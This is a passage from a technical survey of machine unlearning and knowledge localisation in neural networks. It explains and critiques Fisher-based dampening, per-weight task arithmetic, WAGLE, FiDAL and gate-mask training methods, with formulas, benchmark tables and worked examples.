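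$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F^{\text{all}}_i}{F^T_i},\,1\right)\theta_i \quad\text{if } F^T_i>\alpha F^{\text{all}}_i,$$

and leaves the others alone. The output is the same network with some of its weights closer to zero.

Foster and colleagues reached this formula in steps. Zeroing every weight with any Fisher information on the target set would destroy the model, since nearly all weights have some. Zeroing only the weights above the threshold protects the rest, but treats a weight just above the threshold the same as one far above it. They therefore shrink each weight above the threshold in proportion to its ratio. With the settings they used for most of their tests of one network, $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, the result differs little from zeroing, because the method changes only weights with a ratio above 10 and multiplies them by less than 0.1.

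Using all the training data in place of a retain set lets the developer compute $F^{\text{all}}$ once, discard the data, and reuse the result for every later request. This substitution is harmless when the target set is a tiny part of the training data, but it matters for larger target sets. If the target set makes up a share $q$ of the data, $F^{\text{all}}_i$ is at least $qF^T_i$, so the ratio $F^T_i/F^{\text{all}}_i$ can't exceed $1/q$. With $\alpha=10$, no weights are selected if the target set makes up 10% or more of the data.

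In one test, Foster and colleagues removed the class "rocket" from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The method changed 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. A network retrained without rockets reached 72.8% on the other classes. A membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an image was in its training data, had a success rate on rockets of 93.4% before the change, 2.2% after it and 1.0% for the retrained network. The procedure took two minutes, compared with 30 for retraining.

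Dampening worked less well when the data to be forgotten resembled the data to be kept. Pictures of the sea share a broad class with other kinds of image, so a network retrained without them still puts most of them in the right broad class. Retrained versions of two networks classified 91.5% and 95.1% of sea pictures this way. After dampening, the two networks did so for 75.4% and 97.1%, which means the method had removed too much from the first and too little from the second.

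A weight's own value appears in its Optimal Brain Damage score on both sets, so it cancels when one score is divided by the other, and the result equals the ratio of the Fisher information. But the overall size of the effect cancels too. A weight that hardly matters to anything can have a ratio of 100, so the selected weights may include many whose removal makes no difference.

Well-known facts are a bigger problem, because their gradients shrink as the model approaches certainty. In the earlier two-answer example, the squared gradient is 2,500 times smaller at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$. If $F^{\text{all}}$ stayed the same, a weight with a ratio of 100 at $p=0.5$ would have a ratio of 0.04 at $p=0.99$, and the method would leave it untouched.

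The thresholds also need tuning. Foster and colleagues searched for them on two of the classes and chose values of $\alpha$ between 5 and 50. They warn that without a repair step, the model can handle only a limited number of requests before its other abilities decline.

### Scaling an edit weight by weight

*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to language models, but uses the same comparison to scale a change to the weights instead of shrinking the weights themselves. It builds on task arithmetic, which fine-tunes an original model $\theta_0$ on the target set alone to get $\theta_{\text{tgt}}$, and treats the difference $\theta_{\text{tgt}}-\theta_0$ as the direction in which the model learns that material. Subtracting this difference from the full model, which has learned both the target and the retain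 set, should remove what it learned from the target set. But it also removes much of what the model learned from the retain set, because the two sets rely on some of the same weights.

Cai and colleagues give each weight its own multiplier $w_i$:

$$\theta_{\text{new},i}=\theta_{\text{full},i}-w_i(\theta_{\text{tgt},i}-\theta_{0,i}),\qquad w_i=\frac{|g^T_i|^\tau}{|g^T_i|^\tau+|g^R_i|^\tau}.$$

Here $g^T_i$ and $g^R_i$ are the gradients of the average loss on the target and retain sets. The formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The method has a gradient version ($\tau=1$) and a "Fisher" version ($\tau=2$). If a weight's retain gradient is three times its target gradient, the multiplier is 0.25 in the gradient version and 0.1 in the Fisher version. The method changes almost every weight, by different amounts, so it doesn't select a set of weights unless one adds a cutoff.

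"Fisher" is a loose name for the squared version, because Cai and colleagues average the gradients before squaring them, so gradients of opposite sign cancel, as they do within a batch in Adam's running average of squared gradients. Both versions therefore depend only on the ratio $|g^R_i|/|g^T_i|$ and rank the weights in the same order. Squaring only pushes the multipliers closer to 0 or 1.

The cancellation also favours erasure when the target set is small. If a weight matters equally to every example, and its gradients have the same typical size but random signs, averaging over $n$ examples shrinks the gradient by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. With 40 target examples and 3,960 retain examples, the retain gradient is about ten times smaller than the target gradient, so the weight gets a multiplier of 0.91, or 0.99 with squaring, instead of 0.5.

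Those set sizes come from TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to erase some. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can also train a reference model that has never seen the target material. The table has Cai and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2 1B, averaged over tasks that erase 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. Forget quality is the logarithm of the p-value from a statistical test that compares the model with the reference model, and it is zero when the test finds no difference. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model completes word for word after seeing its opening.

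| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Extraction, target set | Extraction, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | −11.81 | 0.599 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
| Plain task arithmetic | −6.17 | 0.495 | 0.059 | 0.207 |
| Gradient multipliers | −0.69 | 0.556 | 0.072 | 0.376 |
| "Fisher" multipliers | −0.87 | 0.562 | 0.080 | 0.414 |
| Reference model | 0 | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.748 |

With the multipliers, the model reproduces nearly twice as much of the retain set as without them, but still only about half as much as the reference model. Some of the improvement may come simply from subtracting less. When Cai and colleagues used the same multiplier for every weight, a well-chosen value gave reasonable forget quality, but the result was very sensitive to that value. Random multipliers gave erratic results. The gradient-based multipliers did better than constant or random ones, which is some evidence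 that they distinguish useful weights from harmful ones.

The gradients were computed on $\theta_0$, the model before it learned the target facts. This avoids the vanishing gradients that occur on facts a model already knows well, but it measures where the model would learn a fact, which may differ from where it stores the fact afterwards. Using the full model instead made almost no difference, perhaps because that model knows the target and retain facts equally well, so both gradients shrink together. The method also requires a version of the model from before it learned the target facts, and no such version exists for facts learned in pretraining, such as Ireland's capital.

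### WAGLE and its two-level problem

WAGLE, the unlearning method of Jia and colleagues, starts from a more ambitious idea. It asks what happens to the target knowledge when a weight changes and the model is then free to recover its other abilities. Let $\epsilon$ contain one multiplier per weight, with 1 for no change and 0 for removal. Let $\ell_f$ be the forget loss, the quantity that an unlearning method minimises to erase the target set. The importance of a rescaling is

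$$\ell_f\big(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)\big)-\ell_f\big(\theta^*(\mathbf 1)\big),\qquad \theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}L_R(\epsilon\odot\theta).$$

The inner problem, on the right, retrains the rescaled model on the retain set. The outer problem measures the effect on the target.

Retraining once per weight is out of the question, so Jia and colleagues use a first-order expansion around $\epsilon=\mathbf 1$. When multiplier $i$ moves, the effective value of weight $i$ changes at the rate $\theta_i+d\theta^*_i/d\epsilon_i$. The derivative $d\theta^*/d\epsilon$, known as the implicit gradient, describes how the retrained weights respond. There is no formula for $\theta^*$ itself, but the gradient of the inner problem must be zero at its minimum, and differentiating that condition gives

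$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla^2_{\epsilon\theta}L_R\,\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}L_R\big]^{-1}.$$

The matrix to invert is the retain Hessian, which has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with seven billion weights. Jia and colleagues replace it with $\gamma I$. This assumes that the retain loss has the same curvature $\gamma$ in every weight and that no two weights interact. They also approximate the mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\epsilon\theta}L_R$ by the retain gradient alone. The response becomes $-g^R_i/\gamma$, and the score is

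$$S_i=\theta_i[\nabla\ell_f]_i-\frac1\gamma[\nabla\ell_r]_i[\nabla\ell_f]_i=[\nabla\ell_f]_i\left(\theta_i-\frac{g^R_i}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\ell_r$ is the retain loss and $[\nabla\ell_r]_i=g^R_i$. The algorithm takes the model and both sets of examples, computes one gradient on each set, ranks the weights by $|S_i|$ and returns a mask of the highest-ranking ones. A restricted update then erases the target. Scoring took about four minutes for Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 30 for the erasure.

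This score represents curvature only by the constant $\gamma$, which Jia and colleagues set separately for each task. They used $10^{-6}$ for TOFU and for WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help with biological or cyber attacks. They used $10^4$ for erasing the Harry Potter books and $10^6$ for reducing toxic output. Their reason for varying $\gamma$ is that when the retain set resembles the model's training data, the model is already near a minimum of the retain loss, so the gradients and estimated curvature are small.

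The choice of $\gamma$ changes what the score measures. If a retain gradient of length 1 were spread evenly over seven billion weights, each entry would be about 0.000012, while a typical weight is around 0.02. At $\gamma=10^{-6}$ the retain term is then about 12, far larger than the weight, and the ranking is almost exactly a ranking by the product of the two gradients. Since WAGLE ranks by absolute size, a large retain gradient moves a weight up the list, and the top places go to weights that matter both to the target and to everything else. At $\gamma=10^4$ the retain term is about a billionth, which leaves the ordinary first-order score $|\theta_i[\nabla\ell_f]_i|$, so neither setting penalises weights for being generally important.

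The derivation also has a gap. For a single weight, the mixed derivative is $g^R_i+\theta_iH_{ii}$, where $H_{ii}$ is the retain curvature, but the approximation drops $\theta_iH_{ii}$. Keeping this term, with $H_{ii}=\gamma$ as in the rest of the derivation, would cancel $\theta_i[\nabla\ell_f]_i$ and leave only the product of gradients. This happens because retraining can undo any nonzero multiplier. If the multiplier is 0.9, for example, retraining can divide the weight by 0.9 and restore the original model exactly. An exact solution to the two-level problem would therefore give every weight a score of zero for any multiplier except 0. A multiplier of 0, which removes the weight, is the case of interest, but a first-order expansion around 1 is least reliable there.

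### How much WAGLE's selection helps

The score may work despite its shaky derivation, and TOFU results with controls give some indication of whether it does. Jia and colleagues erased 10% of the data from Llama-2-7B-chat with three unlearning methods. GradDiff raises the loss on the target set while lowering it on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also pushes the model away from the target answers, but pushes less as those answers become unlikely. Preference optimisation (PO) trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. Each cell below gives the average unlearning score, then the average utility, both averaged over six runs. Higher is better for both.

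| Weights that may change | GradDiff | NPO | PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5164 / 0.8118 | 0.9581 / 0.5616 | 0.7229 / 0.8894 |
| Random selection | 0.4952 / 0.8085 | 0.9548 / 0.4229 | 0.7188 / 0.8772 |
| Largest magnitude | 0.2486 / 0.9017 | 0.2671 / 0.8957 | 0.5884 / 0.4731 |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | 0.3170 / 0.8664 | 0.9403 / 0.6798 | 0.7222 / 0.8671 |
| WAGLE's selection | 0.5346 / 0.8127 | 0.9599 / 0.6189 | 0.7424 / 0.8940 |

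With GradDiff, WAGLE improves the unlearning score by 0.018 over changing all weights and by 0.039 over changing a random selection of them. The score averages four measures, and the whole gain over changing all weights comes from forget quality, which rises from 0.427 to 0.527. Two of the other three measures get slightly worse. Jia and colleagues define forget quality by how clearly a test can distinguish the model's behaviour on the target set from its behaviour on the retain set. A model that answers target questions strangely could therefore score well without resembling a model that never learned the material.

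With NPO, the unlearning scores differ by 0.002 and 0.005, which is too little to interpret without error bars, and Jia and colleagues report none. The selection does seem to matter for utility. WAGLE retains 0.619, compared with 0.562 when all weights may change and 0.423 when weights are selected at random. Most of the gap between WAGLE and random selection comes from questions about the retained invented authors and about real authors. Accuracy on general world facts is nearly the same, at 70% and 68%. Low-rank updates, which train small added matrices without scoring any weights, retain more utility than WAGLE does, at 0.680, but their unlearning score is slightly lower.

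The results are reasonable evidence that freezing particular weights can reduce the side effects of an aggressive unlearning method, but weak evidence that WAGLE finds where knowledge is stored. WAGLE worked best when it selected 80% to 95% of the weights, and a random 80% would contain, on average, four-fifths of whatever it selects. It did favour feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices of attention, and it selected fewer weights from the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly tokens attend to one another.

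WAGLE's advantage was larger on WMDP. After erasure with GradDiff, the Zephyr-7B model scored 55.3% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, when WAGLE chose which weights could change, and 44.6% when all of them could. The erasure was also slightly more effective with WAGLE. But these tests didn't include a random selection of weights for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from WAGLE's score and how much came from freezing some weights.

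### Successive erasure requests

In practice, requests to erase material arrive one after another, and the damage adds up. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, handle this with a selection rule close to WAGLE's product of gradients. Like task arithmetic, their method fine-tunes the model on the target set and then subtracts the change. During fine-tuning it keeps a running number $m_i$ for each weight and updates only the weights for which that number is highest:

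$$m_i \leftarrow m_i+\lambda\, g^T_i g^R_i-\mu M_i.$$

Here $M_i$ is 1 if an earlier request already changed the weight and 0 otherwise, so the last term favours weights that earlier requests left unchanged. Unlike WAGLE, the rule keeps the sign of the product and sums it over many training steps. The method takes the current model, the new target set, a retain set and the record of earlier masks, and it returns an updated model and a longer record.

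The plus sign before the product is puzzling. Wuerkaixi and colleagues intend the mask to minimise the retain loss, and differentiating their objective gives the product with a minus sign. Fine-tuning moves a weight against $g^T_i$, but the later subtraction reverses this, so the final change is in the direction of $g^T_i$. Where $g^T_i$ and $g^R_i$ have the same sign, that change raises the retain loss, so the rule as printed favours the weights whose change would raise it most.

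The method nevertheless did well in the paper's test, in which five groups of four TOFU authors were erased one after another from Phi-1.5, a small language model. Utility fell from 0.524 to 0.453 with the new method, to 0.301 with WAGLE and to 0.296 with plain task arithmetic. WAGLE also erased little at the first request, after which the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was still 0.77, against 0.37 for the new method. Without the masks, the new method's final utility was 0.389, so the masks seem to help. But removing them takes away both the gradient product and the separation between requests, so the benefit could come entirely from the separation.

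### Choosing a matrix for each fact

FiDAL, a method for editing facts, uses Fisher information without a retain set. In *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) object that methods such as ROME edit the same layer for every fact. They describe FiDAL as choosing where to edit at the level of weights, but it selects one or two whole feed-forward matrices, each with about 59 million weights in Llama-3-8B.

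The input is a model and a fact to edit. FiDAL freezes the model and attaches two short trainable vectors, $a$ and $b$, to each feed-forward matrix $W$:

$$\tilde W=W\odot(\mathbf 1+ab^\top).$$

Entry $W_{jk}$ is thus multiplied by $1+a_jb_k$. After 60 training steps on the fact, which adjust only these vectors, FiDAL scores each matrix with $M$ rows and $N$ columns by

$$\hat F=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(F(a_j)+\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}F(b_k)\right),$$

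where $F$ is a squared gradient. It returns the $K$ matrices with the highest scores, and an existing editing method then changes them.

The gradient for $a_j$ is the sum of $g_{jk}W_{jk}b_k$ along row $j$, where $g_{jk}$ is the gradient for $W_{jk}$. FiDAL therefore multiplies first-order importance scores by the entries of $b$, adds them up, and squares the sum. This takes little compute, but it can't show which weights in a row are responsible, and contributions of opposite sign cancel. The formula also leaves out several terms from the exact expression for $ab^\top$. Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that the edited models performed about equally well without them.

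They tested FiDAL on GPT-J, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with three sets of facts, against nine other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, knowledge neurons and ROME. Some of the baseline figures look unreliable. On one set of facts, three of ROME's results are identical for GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, down to the margin of error, and so are three results for another baseline, NSE. Adding FiDAL to an existing editor and leaving the rest unchanged makes for a cleaner comparison. Xu and colleagues did this for three editors with Qwen2.5-7B:

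| Editor | New answer given under another name for the subject | Other valid answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 78.3% → 83.0% | 42.7% → 52.8% |
| UnKE | 76.8% → 82.1% | 48.6% → 61.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 75.2% → 81.4% | 60.8% → 63.4% |

The right-hand column concerns questions with several correct answers, where an edit should change one and leave the others unchanged. All three editors made at least 98% of the requested edits successfully, so the choice of matrix mainly affected how well an edit generalized and how much else it disturbed. With UnKE, FiDAL also did better than editing any single fixed layer, and it added about four seconds per edit. Editing a randomly chosen matrix for each fact would have been a useful further control.

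Without a retain set, FiDAL's score does not prevent it from choosing a matrix that matters to all language. FiDAL relies on the editor and a small limit on the number of matrices that may change to protect other knowledge. When Xu and colleagues raised that limit from one to five, accuracy under other names for the subject rose from 82.1% to 83.5%, but the share of other valid answers preserved fell from 61.1% to 56.1%.

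## Learning a mask over the weights

Importance scores are calculated with all of the model's weights in place. Mask training removes many weights or neurons at once, fully or partly, measures the loss of the remaining model, and adjusts the mask step by step. The loss therefore reflects how the weights or neurons interact.

### The training loop

Mask training begins by freezing the model, so that none of its weights changes at any point. Every candidate weight or neuron then gets a trainable number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, called its gate, and all the gates together form the soft mask. If the candidates are single weights, the model computes with $m_i\theta_i$ in place of $\theta_i$. If they are neurons, each gate multiplies one activation:

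$$\text{ffn}(x)=\sum_j m_j\,\sigma(x\cdot k_j)\,v_j.$$

A gate of 1 leaves its neuron unchanged, a gate of 0 removes it, and a gate of 0.5 halves its contribution.

Each training step runs the masked model on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is", computes the loss, and adds a sparsity penalty that grows with the number of selected candidates. It then uses the gradient to adjust only the gates. After training, a threshold on the gate values determines which candidates are selected, for instance the 1% of neurons in each layer with the highest values.

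For a single weight, the chain rule gives the gate's derivative as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}=\theta_i\,g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at the masked weights. At the start, when every gate is 1, this is the same product that the first-order importance score uses. Later steps compute it again after the other gates have moved. Suppose two neurons both supply "Dublin" and either one is enough. At first, closing one gate barely matters, so both derivatives are small. Once one gate has nearly closed, the derivative for the other grows, and training keeps that gate open.

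### Slimming and the L1 penalty

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, adapted a pruning method called Slimming to look for the neurons behind a single memorised text. All gates start at 1, and training minimises

$$L_T(m)+\lambda\sum_j m_j,$$

clipping every gate to the range from 0 to 1. The sum of the gates' sizes is an L1 penalty, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. After training, the gate values serve as scores, and the method selects the neurons with the highest scores in each layer.

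The trouble with an L1 penalty is that it also shrinks the gates that should stay open. Liu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *ProxSparse*, a pruning method for language models, use a formula that makes this easy to see. Suppose the loss alone would set a gate to $z$, and moving away from $z$ costs $\tfrac12(m-z)^2$. With the penalty $\lambda m$ added, the best value is

$$m=\max(z-\lambda,\,0).$$

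With $\lambda=0.3$, gates that would have been 1, 0.5 and 0.2 end up at 0.7, 0.2 and 0. The weakest gate closes, but the others lose 0.3 each. A fixed penalty of 0.3 for each nonzero gate would have left the first at 1 and closed the other two.

Chang and colleagues report that Slimming tends to leave most gates between 0 and 1, but the final selection must either keep or drop each neuron. If ten neurons each add 1 to the logit margin of "Dublin" and all ten gates end at 0.6, the trained model has a margin of 6. Keeping all ten neurons makes the margin 10, and keeping three makes it 3. Neither of those models was evaluated during training. There is also little reason to prefer a neuron with a gate of 0.61 to one with a gate of 0.59.

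*Cache Me If You Can* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mismatch in a method for saving memory on long texts. The method trains L1-penalised gates to determine which attention heads need the whole text and which need little more than the recent part, then rounds every gate to 0 or 1.

### Random gates

The L0 penalty avoids shrinkage by counting the nonzero gates. It can't be used directly in gradient-based training, because the count jumps by 1 when a gate leaves zero and is flat everywhere else. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) gets around this by making the gates random. If gate $i$ is open with probability $\pi_i$, the expected number of open gates is $\sum_i\pi_i$, which changes smoothly with the probabilities. But the loss still depends on the sampled value of each gate, and a sample that is either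 0 or 1 has no derivative with respect to $\pi_i$.

*The Concrete Distribution* offers a smooth substitute for the yes-or-no draw. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) defines a family of random variables with a temperature $\beta$. For a single gate, one draws $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u-\log(1-u)+\log\alpha}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\log\alpha$ is the gate's trainable number. Since $u$ does not depend on $\log\alpha$, one can hold the draw fixed and differentiate $s$ in the ordinary way. At any temperature, $s$ exceeds 0.5 with probability $\sigma(\log\alpha)$.

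The temperature $\beta$ controls how close the draws come to 0 or 1. At $\log\alpha=0$, about 62% of draws lie between 0.1 and 0.9 when $\beta=2/3$, but only 11% do when $\beta=0.1$. At the zero-temperature limit, every draw is 0 or 1, but the derivative is lost again. At any higher temperature, the gradients are correct on average for the smoothed problem but biased for the original one.

Louizos and colleagues object that a concrete gate is never exactly zero, so the model never runs with a unit fully removed during training. The straight-through estimator fixes this by rounding the gate when the model runs and ignoring the rounding when it computes the gradient. Bayazit and colleagues apply it to a concrete draw:

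$$m=\big[\mathbb 1(s>0.5)-s\big]_{\text{detach}}+s.$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1(s>0.5)$ is 1 if $s$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The model runs with each gate at exactly 0 or 1, but because the gradient computation treats the bracket as a constant, training updates the gates as if $m$ were $s$. For the sparsity penalty, Bayazit and colleagues use the average of $\sigma(\log\alpha_i)$ over all gates. A draw for gate $i$ exceeds 0.5 with probability $\sigma(\log\alpha_i)$, so this average is the expected share of weights selected.

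The straight-through gradient is biased and can point the wrong way. For example, if the loss depends on one gate $m$ as $4m-3m^2$, opening the gate raises the loss from 0 to 1, so the gate should be closed. But the slope at $m=1$ is $-2$, so an update computed with the gate open pushes it further open.

### The hard concrete gate

Louizos and colleagues instead stretch the concrete draw slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cut off the ends:

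$$\bar s=s\,(r-l)+l,\qquad m=\min(1,\max(0,\bar s)),$$

with $l=-0.1$ and $r=1.1$. Any draw that falls below 0 after stretching becomes exactly 0, and any draw above 1 becomes exactly 1. This is the hard concrete gate. Unlike the straight-through estimator, it computes the gradient of the same function that the model runs. That gradient is zero whenever a draw has been cut off, but other draws of the same gate still land in between and tell training which way to move it.

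For a gate with $\log\alpha=0$ and the usual temperature of $2/3$, a draw of $u=0.1$ gives $s=1/28\approx0.036$. Stretching turns this into $-0.057$, and clipping then sets the gate to 0. A draw of $u=0.5$ gives $s=0.5$, which stretching leaves unchanged. A draw of $u=0.9$ gives $s\approx0.964$, which stretching turns into 1.057 and clipping reduces to 1.

The chance that the gate is not zero has a simple formula:

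$$P(m>0)=\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha-\beta\log\frac{-l}{r}\right).$$

$\log(0.1/1.1)\approx-2.398$, and multiplying by $2/3$ gives about $-1.599$. The chance that a gate is non-zero is therefore $\sigma(1.599)\approx0.83$ at $\log\alpha=0$ and $\sigma(-1.401)\approx0.20$ at $\log\alpha=-3$. Adding these chances over all the gates gives the expected number of non-zero gates, which is the expected-L0 penalty. This penalty is differentiable, and computing it requires no random draws.

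The final gate replaces the random draw with $\sigma(\log\alpha)$, then stretches and cuts it in the same way:

| $\log\alpha$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 | Chance of being non-zero | Final gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% | 0.99 | 1 |

The penalty has little effect on a gate that is already very likely to be non-zero. If $p$ is the probability that the gate is non-zero, the derivative of $p$ with respect to $\log\alpha$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.14 at $\log\alpha=0$ and 0.01 at $\log\alpha=3$. An L1 penalty has the same derivative for every gate value.

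Hard concrete gates can still end up neither clearly open nor clearly closed, as the middle row shows, so localisation needs a final threshold here too. Chang and colleagues use $\sigma(\log\alpha)$ as each neuron's score and again select the highest-scoring neurons in each layer. In their tests, hard concrete did slightly better than Slimming overall.

### Masks without random draws

Random gates make training noisy, and the final mask differs from the random masks used in training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, therefore remove the randomness. They give each attention head or neuron a trainable number $z$ and multiply its output by $m=\max(z,0)$, which can be exactly zero or greater than 1.

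To count the open gates, they use a separate score:

$$c=\min\!\big(1,\max\!\big(0,\;1.2\,\sigma\!\big(2.4\,(z-\mu)/\mu\big)-0.1\big)\big).$$

The score rises from 0 at $z=0$ to 1 at $z=2\mu$. As $\mu$ falls from 0.5 towards 0 during training, the score approaches a true count. A gate of 0.3 counts as about 0.23 of a unit at the start and as a whole unit once $\mu$ has fallen to 0.1. An additional penalty on $c(1-c)$ pushes scores towards 0 or 1.

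Huang and colleagues introduced these changes one at a time while removing 20% of the heads and neurons from LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. They kept the weights frozen throughout.

| Mask | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No units removed | 12.62 | 65.96% |
| Hard concrete | 16.52 | 59.95% |
| Hard concrete without random draws, with the penalty on middling scores | 16.30 | 61.74% |
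| The same, with gates that may exceed 1 | 15.36 | 63.92% |
| The same, also trained to match the original model's predictions | 15.20 | 64.13% |

Allowing gates above 1 accounted for most of the improvement in perplexity and about half of that in accuracy. This helps pruning, because the surviving neurons can be amplified to compensate for the missing ones, but it's a drawback for localisation. If a set of neurons reproduces "Dublin" only when amplified, that doesn't show they were enough in the original model. Removing the random draws would suit localisation better, but it brought a smaller gain, and this comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the extra penalty. On a second model, DeepSeekMoE-16B, accuracy differed by less than 0.3 percentage points across the four masks.

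### The price of a gate

With an L0 penalty, each selected unit adds $\lambda$ to the training objective. If the aim is to keep few units and $\lambda=0.01$, a neuron whose removal would raise the loss by only 0.004 is not worth keeping. Too small a $\lambda$ leaves almost every gate open, so the selected set contains most of the model, while too large a $\lambda$ closes even gates needed for the target. If the aim is instead to remove few units, too small a $\lambda$ selects weights whose removal makes no difference, and too large a $\lambda$ may select none.

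A value of $\lambda$ means little outside its own experiment because papers scale the penalty differently. Bayazit and colleagues divide their penalty by the number of weights, so the same $\lambda$ penalizes each gate millions of times less than it would in a plain sum. Louizos and colleagues multiply each gate's penalty by the number of weights it controls, so the penalty for keeping an attention head in GPT-2 small is 128 times the penalty for keeping a neuron.

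The penalty also affects which layers appear important. Louizos and colleagues trained gates and weights together in a digit classifier with layers of 784, 300 and 100 units. Using the same penalty per weight throughout the network left 219, 214 and 100 units, while setting a separate penalty for each layer left 266, 88 and 33. A mask that selects mostly neurons in one layer may therefore partly reflect how the researcher set the penalty.

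Finding a suitable $\lambda$ often takes trial and error. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier using hard concrete gates with different values of $\lambda$. More than 80% of the gates stayed open across several orders of magnitude of $\lambda$, and then the share suddenly dropped below 40%. In *Structured Pruning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wohlwend and Lei (2019) found that the same $\lambda$ could produce models of very different sizes after slight changes to the learning rate or pruning schedule. Chang and colleagues, who tuned the settings of Slimming and hard concrete on five texts per model, also found both methods sensitive to those settings.

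Some set sizes are not optimal for any $\lambda$. Suppose two neurons produce a fact only when they work together. The loss is 5 with neither neuron, 4.5 with one and 1 with both. Keeping one neuron gives a penalized loss of $4.5+\lambda$, which is lower than keeping neither only if $\lambda$ is below 0.5, and lower than keeping both only if $\lambda$ is above 3.5. No $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so the best set jumps from two neurons to none as $\lambda$ increases.

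### Setting a target size

The alternative is to choose the size and let training adjust the price. Wang and colleagues replace the fixed penalty with an augmented Lagrangian:

$$\max_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2}\;\min_{\alpha}\;L(\alpha)+\lambda_1(d-t)+\lambda_2(d-t)^2.$$

Here $L(\alpha)$ is the average loss over random draws of the gates, $d$ is the expected share of open gates, and $t$ is the target share. Wang and colleagues also train the weights, which localisation keeps frozen. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to lower the total, while gradient ascent adjusts the two multipliers to raise it. If 30% of the gates are open and the target is 5%, each step with a learning rate of 0.1 adds 0.025 to $\lambda_1$. The penalty on open gates keeps rising until enough of them close. Wang and colleagues lower $t$ gradually and, at the end, keep the highest gates, in exactly the number the target allows.

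Gallego-Posada and colleagues instead set an upper limit on the share of open gates, so a smaller share also meets it. Their multiplier cannot fall below zero, and they reset it to zero as soon as the mask meets the limit. Otherwise, the value it built up during earlier violations would keep closing gates that the limit allows to stay open.

These methods replace one setting with another, the learning rate of the multipliers. *The Heuristic Core* (2024), a study of subnetworks in pretrained language models, reports that when this rate was too low, the mask removed almost nothing until the target reached about 15%, then overshot, and performance suffered badly. When the rate was too high, the mask had too little time to settle at intermediate sizes. The gates still needed a final threshold, and the value that best matched the target was 0.5 for removing half the units and 0.35 for removing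 70%.

A mask trained for one size may also work poorly at another. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks for several sizes and tested them all with 70% of attention heads limited to nearby text. The mask trained for 70% did best in many task categories. Chang and colleagues take the top 0.1% and the top 0.5% of neurons from a single training run, which assumes that one ranking suits both sizes.

Another disadvantage of a target size for localisation is that nobody knows in advance how many weights hold a fact. A mask trained to select 100 neurons will select about 100 whether the fact depends on ten or a thousand. Training masks of several sizes and comparing their losses gives some indication of how many are needed.

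### Keeping few units or removing few

The same gates can serve two different objectives. A keep-few mask looks for the smallest set that still produces the target knowledge when the other candidates are gone:

$$\min_m\;L_T(m\odot\theta)+\lambda|m|.$$

Here $|m|$ is the number of selected units, or one of the smooth substitutes for it. This is a search for a sufficient set. A remove-few mask looks for the smallest set whose removal destroys the target knowledge and leaves the rest intact:

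$$\min_m\;U_T\big((1-m)\odot\theta\big)+\rho\,K_R\big((1-m)\odot\theta\big)+\lambda|m|.$$

The forget loss $U_T$ is low when the knowledge is gone. $K_R$ measures damage on the retain set, and $\rho$ sets how much that damage counts. This objective favors weights that are necessary for the target but not for everything else, so it is closer to the original selection problem.

A model with three neurons shows how the answers can differ. Neuron A helps the model process any question about a country. Neurons B and C each supply "Dublin", and either one is enough if A is working. Other facts need A but not B or C.

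| Set | "Dublin" if only this set is kept | "Dublin" if this set is removed | Other facts if this set is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| B | Lost | Still there | Still there |
| A and B | Still there | Lost | Lost |
| B and C | Lost | Lost | Still there |

The keep-few answer is A and B, or equally A and C, so it includes the general neuron and only one of the two copies. The remove-few answer is B and C, but it would be A alone without the retain term.

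Chang and colleagues train both of their masks to keep few neurons, using only the loss on the memorised text, and then test the selected neurons by removing them. In the example, removing A and B would erase the target, "Dublin", so the test would seem to succeed, but the removal would also erase the other facts. Removing only B would not erase "Dublin", because C would take over.

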